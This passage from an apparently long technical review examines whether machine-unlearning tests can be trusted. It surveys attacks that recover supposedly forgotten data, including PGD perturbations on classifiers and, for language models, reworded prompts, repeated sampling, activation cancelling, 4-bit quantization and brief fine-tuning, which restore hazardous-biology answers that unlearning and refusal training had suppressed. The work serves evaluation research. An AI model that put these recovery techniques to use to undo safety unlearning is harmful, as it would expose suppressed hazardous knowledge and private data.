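A tester with a modest budget can still find out how much a low-compute attack misses. She could fine-tune a small model on documents like those in the forget set, unlearn some of them, and run both that attack and U-LiRA. Gulati and Wunder suggest a similar way to limit exact retraining, in which the provider validates a test with a few retrained models and then uses it for many deletion requests. Neither approach extends to documents from pretraining. For those, she may have only the low-compute attack and no good estimate of its power, so its failure should hardly change her mind about whether the documents' influence is gone.

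## Can slightly altered inputs reveal what a classifier was meant to forget?

A membership inference attack usually shows the model a forget example exactly as it appeared in training. A company could defeat this test by training its model to give a wrong answer for that exact picture and little else. The model might label Ruth Hale's photograph of a loaf "stone", but label it "bread" again after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a human to notice. If a model retrained without the photograph gets the altered copy wrong, the company's model may have kept something from the original photograph.

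A classifier divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label. An approximate unlearning method may move a boundary just far enough to put the loaf in the wrong region, while nearly identical pictures stay in the right one.

### Searching for a picture the model still recognises

Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, look for these nearby pictures with a search they call the Unlearning Mapping Attack. The tester needs the forget set and full access to the model before and after unlearning. For each forget picture, she proceeds as follows:

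1. She adds a little random noise to the picture.
2. She measures how far the unlearned model's output for the altered picture is from the original model's output for the unaltered one.
3. She uses the gradient to find which way to change each colour value to reduce that difference, and moves every value one small step that way.
4. If a value has moved further from the original than a fixed limit allows, she brings it back to the limit.
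5. She repeats steps 2 to 4, perhaps 100 times.

This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Attackers normally use it to make a classifier give wrong answers, but Xuan and Li use it to recover the right one. They set the limit at 8/255 or 16/255 of the colour scale, which is 8 or 16 brightness levels.

In their main experiments, the forget set was a whole class, such as every aeroplane in CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of the forgotten aeroplanes that each model labelled correctly.

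| Model | Unaltered | Up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random labels | 0% | 5.8% | 26.6% |
| SalUn, which changes mainly the parameters that matter most for the forget set | 0% | 7.1% | 26.9% |
| Trained further with parameters pushed towards zero | 0% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Trained further on the retain set | 20.6% | 99.96% | 99.98% |

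The search recovered almost all of the aeroplanes that the fourth model seemed to have forgotten completely. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, every approximate method reached at least 99.7% within 8 levels, while the retrained model stayed at 0%.

These results are good evidence against a provider who claims that the class is gone. But the retrained model is an unusually easy comparison, because it never saw a picture labelled "aeroplane" and so learned never to use that label. PGD can often push a classifier towards a chosen label from almost any starting picture. If it could get frog pictures labelled "aeroplane" just as easily, its success would show that the model can still use the label, but not that it retains information about the forgotten pictures.

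Hale's request is different, since she wants some pictures of bread removed while other customers' stay. Xuan and Li also tested the removal of individual pictures. On CIFAR-10, the retrained model labelled 93.78% of the forget set correctly before the attack and 99.98% after an attack limited to 8 levels. The approximate methods all scored between 99.96% and 100% after the attack.

Xuan and Li conclude that even retraining lacks robustness, because an attacker can make the model "rerecognize" the pictures. But the retrained model was never trained on them, so it can't be recognising them again. An attack that succeeds this often on a model that retained none of the data can't show that another model retained some. If the attack failed on Hale's loaf, that might even suggest that the company's model differs from a retrained one.

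They also attacked models that fill in the missing parts of a picture. After one unlearning method, the output for forgotten pictures differed from the original model's by about 7.6 brightness levels per colour value, and the attack reduced this difference to 0.3. But they had no retrained model for comparison. The attack also searched for alterations that would reproduce the original model's output, so the alterations themselves may have supplied part of that output.

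### Measuring residual knowledge

*The Unseen Threat* makes the comparison with a retrained model part of its definition. For a forget picture x with the correct label y, residual knowledge is the ratio

r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y],

where m is the unlearned model, a is a retrained one, and x′ is a randomly altered copy of x within a chosen distance. The researchers estimate it by giving both models the same 100 altered copies. If the company's model labels 90 copies of the loaf "bread" and the retrained model labels 60 that way, r is 1.5. A ratio above 1 counts as residual knowledge.

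The main experiment used a ResNet-18 classifier and a forget set of 2,000 aeroplane images, half of those in the CIFAR-10 training data. The researchers report that over 7% of the forget set showed residual knowledge at a perturbation norm of about 0.03. This figure is for one unlearning method, noisy gradient descent, which trains the model further on the retain set while adding random noise to each update. The researchers altered the images by adding random noise rather than by searching for effective changes. The 0.03 was the standard deviation of that noise on each colour value, or about 8 brightness levels.

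This model was worse than the retrained one on most of the forget set, with the 7% as exceptions. At the highest noise level, it recognised only 9% of the altered copies, compared with 73% for the retrained model.

The true share of exceptions may be higher. The paper reports a share of 0% with no noise, but its error and disagreement rates imply that the unlearned model was right and the retrained model wrong on at least 4.8% of the forget set. The discrepancy probably arises because r is undefined when the retrained model gets every copy wrong, which excludes the clearest cases from the count.

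In a smaller experiment with 100 forget pictures and a different method, the share reached 48%. But both models in that experiment started from one trained on all of CIFAR-10, including the forget pictures, so the "retrained" model had seen them too.

Results varied by unlearning method. On CIFAR-10 with random noise, further training on the retain set left the average ratio about as high as in the original model. Training in reverse on the forget set brought the ratio below 1 even without noise, but the model then mislabelled 61% of the forget set, compared with 9% for the retrained model. Selective Synaptic Dampening overshot in the same way.

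The results also depended on how the pictures were altered. In the smaller experiment, most methods had ratios above 1 with random noise, but several of these ratios fell to about 1 with a ten-step PGD search. The researchers ran these searches on the unlearned model and gave the same altered pictures to the retrained one. A picture tailored to one model may affect another differently, regardless of what either model has retained.

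### Would two retrained models differ as much?

The paper treats the retrained model's residual knowledge as exactly 1, which is true when a model is compared with itself. But two retrained models usually differ slightly, so a tester has to compare two of them to know what ratio to expect from actual retraining.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of ResNet-18 classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 data with different random seeds, which set a model's starting values and the order of its training examples. The two models disagreed on new pictures almost as often as each was wrong, typically at 77% to 100% of the error rate. The forget set is also new to a retrained model. In *The Unseen Threat*, retrained models mislabelled about 9.5% of it, so two of them might disagree on roughly 7% to 9.5% of the unaltered pictures. This estimate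 is rough because the forget set contains only aeroplanes and the rule describes all classes together. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also found substantial disagreement between repeated trainings, some of it on pictures that the models usually get right.

Two retrained models are interchangeable, so r should be above 1 about as often as below 1. If they correctly classified different numbers of altered copies for 14% of the forget set, about 7% of the set would show "residual knowledge" by chance. A 14% difference seems quite possible, given that the retrained model mislabelled 27% of the copies at the highest noise level.

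Random differences between models also tend to push the average ratio above 1, even when neither model has retained anything. If one retrained model recognises 90 copies and another 60, r is 1.5 or 0.67 depending on which count is the numerator, and these two values average about 1.08.

There is some evidence that seeds matter less. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) trained models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with five seeds and measured how far each picture was from a boundary. The distances varied less between seeds than between pictures. But MNIST is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10, and the variation between seeds could still be large enough to affect r.

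A suitable control would be to train, say, ten models without the forget set, treat each in turn as the unlearned one, and run the same test against the other nine. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines a similar measure, the average disagreement between pairs of models from repeated training runs. Only a ratio clearly outside the range for retrained pairs would be evidence of retained data. This control is even more important for a gradient search than for random noise, because the search tailors the pictures to one of the two models.

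The tester should also try aeroplanes that were never in the training data. The original model trained on twice as many aeroplanes as the retrained one, so its unlearned version may be better at recognising aeroplanes in general. The forget set would then still be influencing the model, but this wouldn't show that the model retains information about any particular picture.

### What the two propositions prove

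*The Unseen Threat* also argues that disagreement is inevitable even when a provider has a formal guarantee called (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between unlearned and retrained models. The same ε and δ apply to anything computed from the model, including an altered picture that someone finds by searching its parameters.

The first proposition states that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), the chance of finding a given altered picture differs between the two kinds of model by a factor of at least e^2ε. But the lemma behind it proves only that such a difference occurs with *at most* that probability, so it doesn't show that the difference ever occurs.

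A company that simply retrains is a counterexample. Its models have the same distribution as the reference models, so they satisfy the guarantee for any values, including ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The proposition would then predict a difference about 3.2% of the time, but the true probability is zero. The proof instead supports an upper limit on how often one result can favour either kind of model by more than e^2ε. This limit applies to anything computed from the models and doesn't show that altered pictures are especially revealing.

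The second proposition treats pictures as points on a sphere and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of its surface. In many dimensions, a region that covers half a sphere is close to almost everything else. On a sphere of radius 1, the share of points farther than τ from such a region is at most

√(π/8) × e^(−(d − 1)τ²/2).

A CIFAR-10 picture has d = 3,072 colour values, so the share is at most 16% for τ = 0.03 and about one in seven million for τ = 0.1. So if the models disagree on half the sphere, almost every point is very close to one where they disagree.

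This is a strong assumption, since it assumes disagreement on at least half of all possible inputs. The paper says it is easily satisfied with more than two labels. That may be true of random static, which makes up nearly all of the sphere, but the researchers don't measure it. On the unaltered forget set, the retrained model agreed with the one produced by noisy gradient descent about 82% of the time. Real photographs also occupy a tiny part of the sphere, so they could all be exceptions. We can therefore infer little about Hale's loaf from the proposition.

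Its conclusion is also weaker than "inevitable" suggests. The stated probability includes the same factor, 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), which the proof again wrongly treats as a minimum. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, that factor is only about 0.003%.

The paper also claims that two models can't disagree if ε and δ are both zero. But zero means only that the models have the same distribution, so they can still disagree, just as two fair coins can land differently. Retraining meets this standard exactly, yet models retrained with different seeds disagree. Disagreement near a forget picture may well be common, but it doesn't by itself show that a model has retained data.

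### Training the model to fail on altered copies

The researchers propose a repair called RURK. It trains the original model a little further, lowering its error on the retain set while raising it on the forget set and on altered copies of the forget pictures. Ideally, the model would still recognise these copies, but finding such copies takes a lot of computation, so in the main experiments the researchers used one randomly altered copy of each picture at a time.

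RURK came close to matching the retrained model on the standard measures. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy and its resistance to a simple membership attack differed from the retrained model's by an average of 2.65 percentage points. The average difference was 2.71 points for the next best method, which trains in reverse on the forget set and normally on the retain set.

RURK kept residual knowledge near 1 for small amounts of noise and lowered it below 1 for larger amounts. The table shows how many altered copies of the CIFAR-10 forget pictures each model recognised.

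| Noise on each colour value | Original | Retrained | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 89.8% | 88.9% |
| 0.0125 | 99.4% | 85.2% | 76.7% |
| 0.0314 | 83.4% | 73.3% | 38.1% |

At the highest noise level, the RURK model recognised only about half as many copies as the retrained model. At every noise level, it also disagreed with the retrained model more often than the original model did, even though the original had unlearned nothing.

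According to the paper, a ratio below 1 is more tolerable than one above 1, because the model can no longer recognise the pictures. That is reasonable if the company promised Hale that nobody could get the old label back. But if the model is unusually bad at recognising altered copies of her photographs, and not similar pictures, that could reveal the deletion, as nonsense answers about her would.

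### What a failed search establishes

If PGD doesn't find an altered picture that the model recognises, the tester knows only that this search found none within this distance of these starting points. For SalUn on CIFAR-10, doubling the distance limit from 8 to 16 levels raised the attack's success rate from 7% to 27%. More steps generally helped too, but overly large steps made the search less effective. At 16 levels, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points between runs.

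Xuan and Li acknowledge that their search doesn't cover all possible alterations. The search follows the gradient from its starting point and can get stuck before reaching a picture that would work. Testing every alteration is infeasible, because changes of up to 8 levels give most of a picture's 3,072 colour values 17 possible settings, which makes as many as 10^3,780 altered copies.

One argument is that a failed attack still strengthens the case that the model has unlearned the data. This is fair when the model was meant to forget a whole class, because the attack fails on retrained models and often succeeds on badly unlearned ones. It doesn't work for individual pictures, because the attack succeeds on retrained models too.

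Training a model against one kind of alteration can protect it against others. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, RURK used random noise in training, and residual knowledge also stayed near or below 1 under two gradient searches, one of them PGD. But in the smaller experiment, PGD could still find residual knowledge at low noise settings where random noise and the simpler search gave ratios near 1. Training with much stronger noise made PGD less effective, but the model then mislabelled about 30% of the forget set, compared with 8% for the retrained model, and its accuracy on new pictures was 7 points lower.

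All these tests make small changes to individual pixels. None of them rotates or crops the image of the loaf, or searches directly for copies that the unlearned model recognises but several retrained models don't. The results therefore don't show whether RURK would withstand those attacks.

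## How have language models that passed one test fared against stronger ones?

For a language model, rewording a question is the closest equivalent to altering a photograph's pixels. A model might answer nonsense when asked what Ruth Hale is allergic to, yet give the right answer when asked to fill in her medical form. A tester who has the model's parameters can do much more than reword questions. Since 2024, several groups have given harder tests to models that had already passed one, so there is now some evidence of how reliable the first results were.

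### Rewording and translating the question

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on TOFU's fictitious authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors: RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. NPO pushes the probability of the forgotten answers below what the original model gave them. SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers.

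On TOFU's standard measure, "forget quality", NPO and AltPO scored 0.919, SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for a difference between the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retain set, based on the probabilities each gives to prepared right and wrong answers. A high score means that the test found no clear difference, so it is itself a failed attack. The attack was weak because it used only 40 questions. At the usual 5% level, the test would detect a difference only if the two models' distributions were about 30 percentage points apart at some point.

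The researchers then had another language model write prompts of eight kinds, including role play, claims of authority and multiple choice, and rewrite the ones that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. Success rates on the unlearned models ranged from 72.8% (NPO) to 84.3% (RMU), compared with 87.5% on the original model.

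These rates are hard to interpret without the rate for a model that was never trained on data about the two authors, and that rate might not be low. In the paper's main example, a prompt that appeals to academic research gets SimNPO to output that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from his surname. The judge also gave a score of 0.739 to a reply that listed his father's job as architect and his mother's as journalist, when the correct answers were florist and game developer.

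One of the researchers checked ten hand-picked replies and agreed with the judge on seven. The researcher found no leak in four of them, but the judge had counted two of those four as successes. If that rate held generally, a model that invented every answer would seem to leak half the time. Ten hand-picked replies can neither establish that rate nor rule it out. The judge's scores did correlate closely (0.924) with a measure of shared wording, but a wrong answer in the right sentence pattern shares most of its words with the correct one.

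Some of the leaks are still convincing. The NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence that no model would guess, about how one author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's sociological expertise. The evidence is weakest for RMU, which had the highest success rate. Two of its three audited replies leaked nothing, and the third mostly elaborated on what was already in the question.

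It is also unclear how much the clever wording mattered. One of the eight kinds of prompt did little more than ask the original question and request a full answer, yet it succeeded between 77.5% and 82.5% of the time. Much of the gap between the two tests may therefore arise because forget quality is calculated from probabilities for prepared answers, while the judge evaluates what the model writes.

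Translated questions recovered far less. Gupta and colleagues translated the 40 questions into seven languages and counted leaks in 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%). The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But they counted leaks by shared wording, and a correct reply in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference answer. Unless they translated the replies before scoring them, the low rate may be due more to the scoring than to the model.

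There is other evidence that translation is a weak test. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried translated prompts on their unlearned models and stopped using the prompts because they consistently failed. But brief further training recovered most of the knowledge for nearly all the unlearning methods they studied.

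Whether a method passes can also depend on who chose the measure. Gupta and colleagues tested SPUL and ICUL, two methods that add to the prompt and leave the model's parameters unchanged. As the forget set grew from 2 authors to 20, SPUL's scores barely changed on its inventors' measures, but its forget quality fell from 0.266 to about 0.001. ICUL's forget quality fell from 0.405 to 0.006.

### Asking the same question many times

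Testers often look only at a model's most likely answer, but most chatbots draw each word at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose the company's model names penicillin as Hale's allergy 4% of the time. A tester who looked only at the most likely answer would never see this, but one who asked 100 times would have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. A retrained model might also say "penicillin" sometimes, since it is a common allergy, so only a rate higher than the retrained model's would be evidence that the company's model had not unlearned Hale's data.

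Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, turned repeated sampling into a measurement. If S of n sampled answers leak, they calculate the upper confidence bound

M = B(1 − α; S + 1, n − S),

where B is a quantile of the beta distribution and α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,024 samples and no leaks, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%.

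Researchers tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The unlearning seemed to have worked when they looked only at the model's most likely answers, but sampling produced correct ones. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10%. The model may have leaked less often than that, because the bound also depends on the number of samples. With only 28 samples, the bound would be just over 10% even if none of them leaked, whereas with 1,024 samples it would take about 86 leaks to reach that level. An upper bound is therefore much better for showing that leaks are rare than for showing that they are common.

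Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that the bound also covers only the exact prompt tested. They propose training the model to vary its answers less on questions about the forget set. This reduced leaks under sampling, but a model can give the same evasive answer every time and still retain the right one, so repeated sampling is a weaker test after such training.

### Reading the model's internal activity

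A language model computes its reply in layers, and it could reach the right answer in one layer but suppress it in a later one. Prompts might never reveal this, but a tester who has the model's parameters can look for it with the logit lens, which converts the numbers at each layer into the word the model would favour if it stopped there.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used the logit lens and several stronger methods on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained a copy of Zephyr to refuse hazardous questions, which is not a method for removing knowledge. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the four-choice biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4% and guessing gives 25%.

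| Test | RMU | NPO | Trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading the layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Prompt search adapted to unlearning | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Cancelling one pattern of activity per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

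A tester can't tell the three models apart by asking direct questions. Reading the layers identifies the model that only refuses to answer, so this test can detect at least one kind of suppression. But it finds almost nothing in the RMU model, and a tester who stopped there could reasonably have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge.

The fourth row shows that this would have been wrong. When the researchers cancelled the disturbance that RMU causes in the model's internal activity, without changing any parameters, accuracy returned to the original level. They calculated the correction by comparing the unlearned model with the original, so it could have carried some information from the original. But they used the same correction for every question, and it is hard to see how it could supply over a thousand separate answers. A test that works on one kind of suppression can therefore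 miss another almost completely.

The NPO model resisted these attacks better, and none of those in the table brought it back to 64.4%. But all three models recovered fully when Łucki and colleagues trained each on 1,000 retain-set examples instead of ten. The earlier results alone could have wrongly suggested that NPO had removed part of the knowledge.

The prompt search is Enhanced GCG, which Feng and colleagues suspect of supplying some of the answers. Its history also suggests that a model that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger version. Earlier researchers had reported that standard GCG didn't work against RMU, and the attack succeeded only after Łucki and colleagues adapted it to RMU.

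### Rounding the parameters

Companies often quantize a model, which means storing its parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that this can accidentally undo unlearning.

With N bits per parameter, quantization rounds each one to the nearest multiple of

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N − 1),

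where max|w| is the largest parameter in the group. If the largest is 200, the multiples are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8. Now suppose unlearning moves a parameter from 30 to 33. With 4 bits both values round to 25, so the change disappears. With 8 bits they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, and the change survives. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to avoid damaging the model, so rounding to 4 bits can wipe out many of them at once.

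The researchers tested this on news articles and the Harry Potter novels. The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The retrained model in this experiment was fine-tuned without the novels.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Reverse training, kept close to the original on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
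| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO with normal training on the retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Reverse training with normal training on the retain set | 0.0 | 17.9 |

The third and fourth models look almost exactly like the retrained one at full precision, but at 4 bits they reproduce the novels nearly as well as the original model. Rounding to 8 bits changed little, as expected from the arithmetic.

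Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with some protection for retained material kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. They seem to calculate these shares from the original model's score alone, which overstates the failure a little because the retrained model scores above zero. If we count from the retrained model's score of 13.6, the third model recovered 86% of the gap to the original's score, but the last recovered only 6%.

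Unlike attacks that use prompts or training text, quantization by simple rounding can't supply the answer, so whatever comes back must have been in the parameters already. A company might also quantize its model anyway. If the company tested Hale's deletion at full precision and then gave customers a 4-bit version, it would not have tested the model they received.

A membership test would have revealed the problem earlier. The benchmark includes one that scores the retrained model at 0, and the original model scored −57.5 on the novels. The four unlearned models in the table scored between −40.7 and −56.5 before any rounding. They had passed a test of what they would recite, but they failed this test of whether they still treated the novels as familiar.

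The researchers also devised a remedy that makes larger changes to the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. It lowered the third model's score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4. For the last model, it cut the score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. Larger changes are harder to round away, but unlearning that holds up after rounding may not hold up after further training.

### Training the model a little further

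The tests so far check for knowledge in the model without changing it, except for small corrections. Further training can recover knowledge that is still in the parameters but no longer affects the model's answers. To avoid teaching the model the answers, Deeb and Roger kept some facts out of the training, and others have trained on text that doesn't contain the answers.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, made Zephyr unlearn hazardous biology and then trained it on general material based on public articles. They first checked that this material didn't directly answer any test question. GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 1 to 10. The average was 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after unlearning by reverse training on the forget set, and 5.2 after the further training.

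That looks like almost complete recovery, but part of it may be recovered fluency rather than knowledge. The paper's example of an unlearned model's output is garbled, and nearly any further training would help such a model write sentences again. A fluent but wrong answer could score higher than gibberish.

Their experiment with names avoids this problem. They trained a Llama 2 model on lists of common names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared together several times, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they trained it on text that stopped at "Anthony" and counted how often it then produced "Anthony Mark".

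| Further training | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The training text never included "Mark" after "Anthony", so the model must have retained the pair. Even gibberish brought it back 9% of the time, and a list of women's names did so 20% of the time.

The first column of results matters most to someone like Hale, whose allergy appears in a single file. The attack found nothing when the pair appeared once, although the model had memorized its training lists. Unlearning may have removed rare facts more thoroughly, or the attack may be bad at finding them. Either way, a tester who had measured the attack's power on often-repeated facts would be too confident about Hale's allergy.

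Hu and colleagues report other failures of relearning attacks. In a test with TOFU, relearning recovered unseen book titles more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more unlearning. Training for more than 40 steps also made the attack less effective. A model unlearned with RMU recovered easily on multiple-choice questions but couldn't relearn to complete sentences.

More recently, Yoon and colleagues have argued that relearning works mainly because the new text resembles the forget set in sentence structure, more than in topic. When they made the forget set's structure less repetitive, harmless text restored the content less readily. The unlearning may have removed more of the content, or it may have blocked only the route this attack uses. Testing with a different attack would be necessary to distinguish these explanations.

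Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, saved eight versions as each method ran, and added one model that another group had published. They attacked all 65 models with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes a model's internal activity or parameters. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the original model and the best version from four of the methods.

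| Model | Direct questions | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting, which diverts activity on the forbidden topic | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM, which trains the model to imitate ignorance | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR, which trains the model to resist further training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The other four methods ended between 64% and 67% after tampering. Only TAR resisted tampering, but it left its models barely able to hold a conversation. They scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original.

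Che and colleagues describe all their training attacks as taking 16 steps or fewer, though their list of settings includes some of 25 and 50. In their most telling result, a single training step on 64 passages from biology papers without the hazardous material raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. No model could learn the subject from that, so the knowledge must already have been in the models.

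### Can a strong attack stand in for the weaker ones?

This record suggests that direct questions are a weak test of unlearning, but that passing a stronger test could mean more. Someone who can retrain a model can also type any prompt into it, so the best possible attack with full access must be at least as strong as the best possible prompt. If a company could show that no attack with full access recovers Hale's allergy, it wouldn't need to try every prompt. Engineers similarly test a bridge with more weight than they expect it to carry.

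Testers run particular attacks, not the best possible ones, so they have to find out by experiment whether a given training attack is stronger than a given prompt. Che and colleagues compared the two on 65 models, using the better of two kinds of training attack for each model. On 64 of the models, it recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks.

The team also ran a harder check, using a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute. Only the team members at the institute knew how it worked. Training attacks did at least as well as the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. A company that used training attacks to estimate the worst case would therefore have underestimated the private attack on the other five models, or about 8%.

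That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 65 models all came from one original model and almost all were made with one of eight methods, so they are far from 65 independent trials. Even if the rule had held without exception across eight independent methods, the 95% upper bound on how often it fails for a new method would be about 31%.

Hardly any well-unlearned model in these experiments survived a training attack, which is the situation where a company would want to use the rule to argue that prompts would fail too. The evidence for the rule therefore comes mostly from cases where the training attack succeeded. The clearest case where it largely failed is TAR, whose models were too damaged to be of much use.

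The rule may not hold for other questions either. Che and colleagues used results on WMDP-Bio to predict performance on a separate biology test from the institute. After they allowed for the general similarity between the two tests, the results of most tampering attacks predicted little about performance on the second test. An attack's failure on questions about one subject doesn't show that it would fail on questions about another.

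Still, the training attacks are a good place to start, partly because they need little compute. Each took at most a few dozen updates to the model, while one of the prompt searches ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times. The prompt attacks also largely succeeded and failed together, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so a sixth prompt attack would probably have added little. The training attacks were a better guide to what prompts might eventually achieve. Ready-made prompt attacks got RMU only to 34% in this study, below the 57% that tampering reached, but the adapted search by Łucki and colleagues got another RMU model to 53.9%.

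A successful training attack doesn't show that prompts can recover the content too. Training raised the rerouted model to 66%, but prompts had raised it only to 28%. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and claims only that prompts can't recover the content, a successful training attack casts doubt on that claim but doesn't refute it.

### Models that never had the knowledge

These tests are informative only if some model can pass them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. Che and colleagues used different settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the difference between one step and 10,000 is too large for settings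 alone to explain.

This supports the view that unlearned models recover so quickly because they never lost the knowledge. A model that has to learn a subject from the attacker's text takes much longer. Even a filtered model, though, can use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. Filtering also doesn't help Hale, whose file was already in the training data when she asked for its removal.

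*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes an edited model and trains a second one, which starts with partly or wholly random parameters, to imitate its outputs. Knowledge that the first model retains but doesn't express in its outputs tends not to reach the second. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the second model resisted relearning about as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation.

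This would give Hale a better reason than a failed prompt attack to believe that nobody can recover her allergy. But it wouldn't show that her file had no influence, because the second model learned from the outputs of a model trained on the file and could have picked up a faint effect.

### How far to trust a pass in 2026

Most of the results above are from 2024, and developers have since changed both the models and the methods. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. But Che and colleagues confirmed the basic finding on a wider range of methods in 2025, and Gupta and colleagues still found verbatim leaks in August 2026 from models with excellent scores on standard metrics.

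Six of the eight methods that Che and colleagues tested left a model that could still hold a conversation. All six passed a test of direct questions, with scores between 24% and 32%, but tampering then raised each score by more than 30 points. These methods aren't a random sample, because researchers tend to attack well-known methods and to publish the attacks that work. If they were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 61% of all such methods would fail in the same way.

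Passing a test of direct questions also barely changes the probability that a model retains the knowledge, because inventors usually tune their unlearning methods against such questions. Withstanding a training attack would be much stronger evidence of unlearning, especially if the attack recovers knowledge from other unlearned models but not from models trained on filtered data.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that a method can suppress the target information well and still leave an auditor no measurable sign that any unlearning took place. It proposes GapWiden, which pushes the forgotten answers away from the retained ones until the auditor can tell them apart. This would help Hale show that the company had done something about her file. But a model retrained without her file would have no such artificial gap, so a clear gap is evidence that the company edited the model,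 not that it removed her data.

The last table collects the main cases in which a model passed one test and then met another.

| Method and model | Test passed | Later test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Forget quality of 0.919 | Reworded prompts | 72.8% judged to leak (original 87.5%), with an unreliable judge | Gupta and colleagues, 2026 |
| Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter | Most likely answer | Repeated sampling | Upper bound on leaks above 10% for 38% of questions | Scholten and colleagues, 2024 |
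| RMU, Zephyr | Direct questions (29.9%) and reading the layers (31.8%) | Cancelling one pattern of activity per layer | 64.7% (original 64.4%) | Łucki and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reverse training kept close to the original, Harry Potter novels | Reciting passages: 13.0 (retrained 14.3) | Rounding to 4 bits | 75.6 (retrained 13.6) | Zhang and colleagues, 2024 |
| Reverse training, Zephyr | Answer quality: 1.67 out of 10 | Training on general public material | 5.2 (original 5.92), partly regained fluency | Hu and colleagues, 2024 |
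| Representation rerouting, Llama 3 | Direct questions (26%) and five prompt attacks (28% at best) | Tampering | 66% (original 70%) | Che and colleagues, 2025 |
| TAR, Llama 3 | Direct questions (28%) and five prompt attacks (29% at best) | Tampering | 36%, but the model could barely converse | Che and colleagues, 2025 |

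## Can attack results be turned into a numerical guarantee?

A provider may want to give customers a number instead of a list of failed attacks. The usual choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about one person's data. Differential privacy expresses a guarantee as two numbers, ε and δ, with smaller values meaning stronger protection. A successful attack can show that ε is at least a certain size, but a guarantee requires showing that ε is at most a certain size, which a failed attack can rarely do.

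### From an attack to a value of ε

Let U be the model that comes out of unlearning and R the model that comes out of retraining, both of which vary from run to run. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

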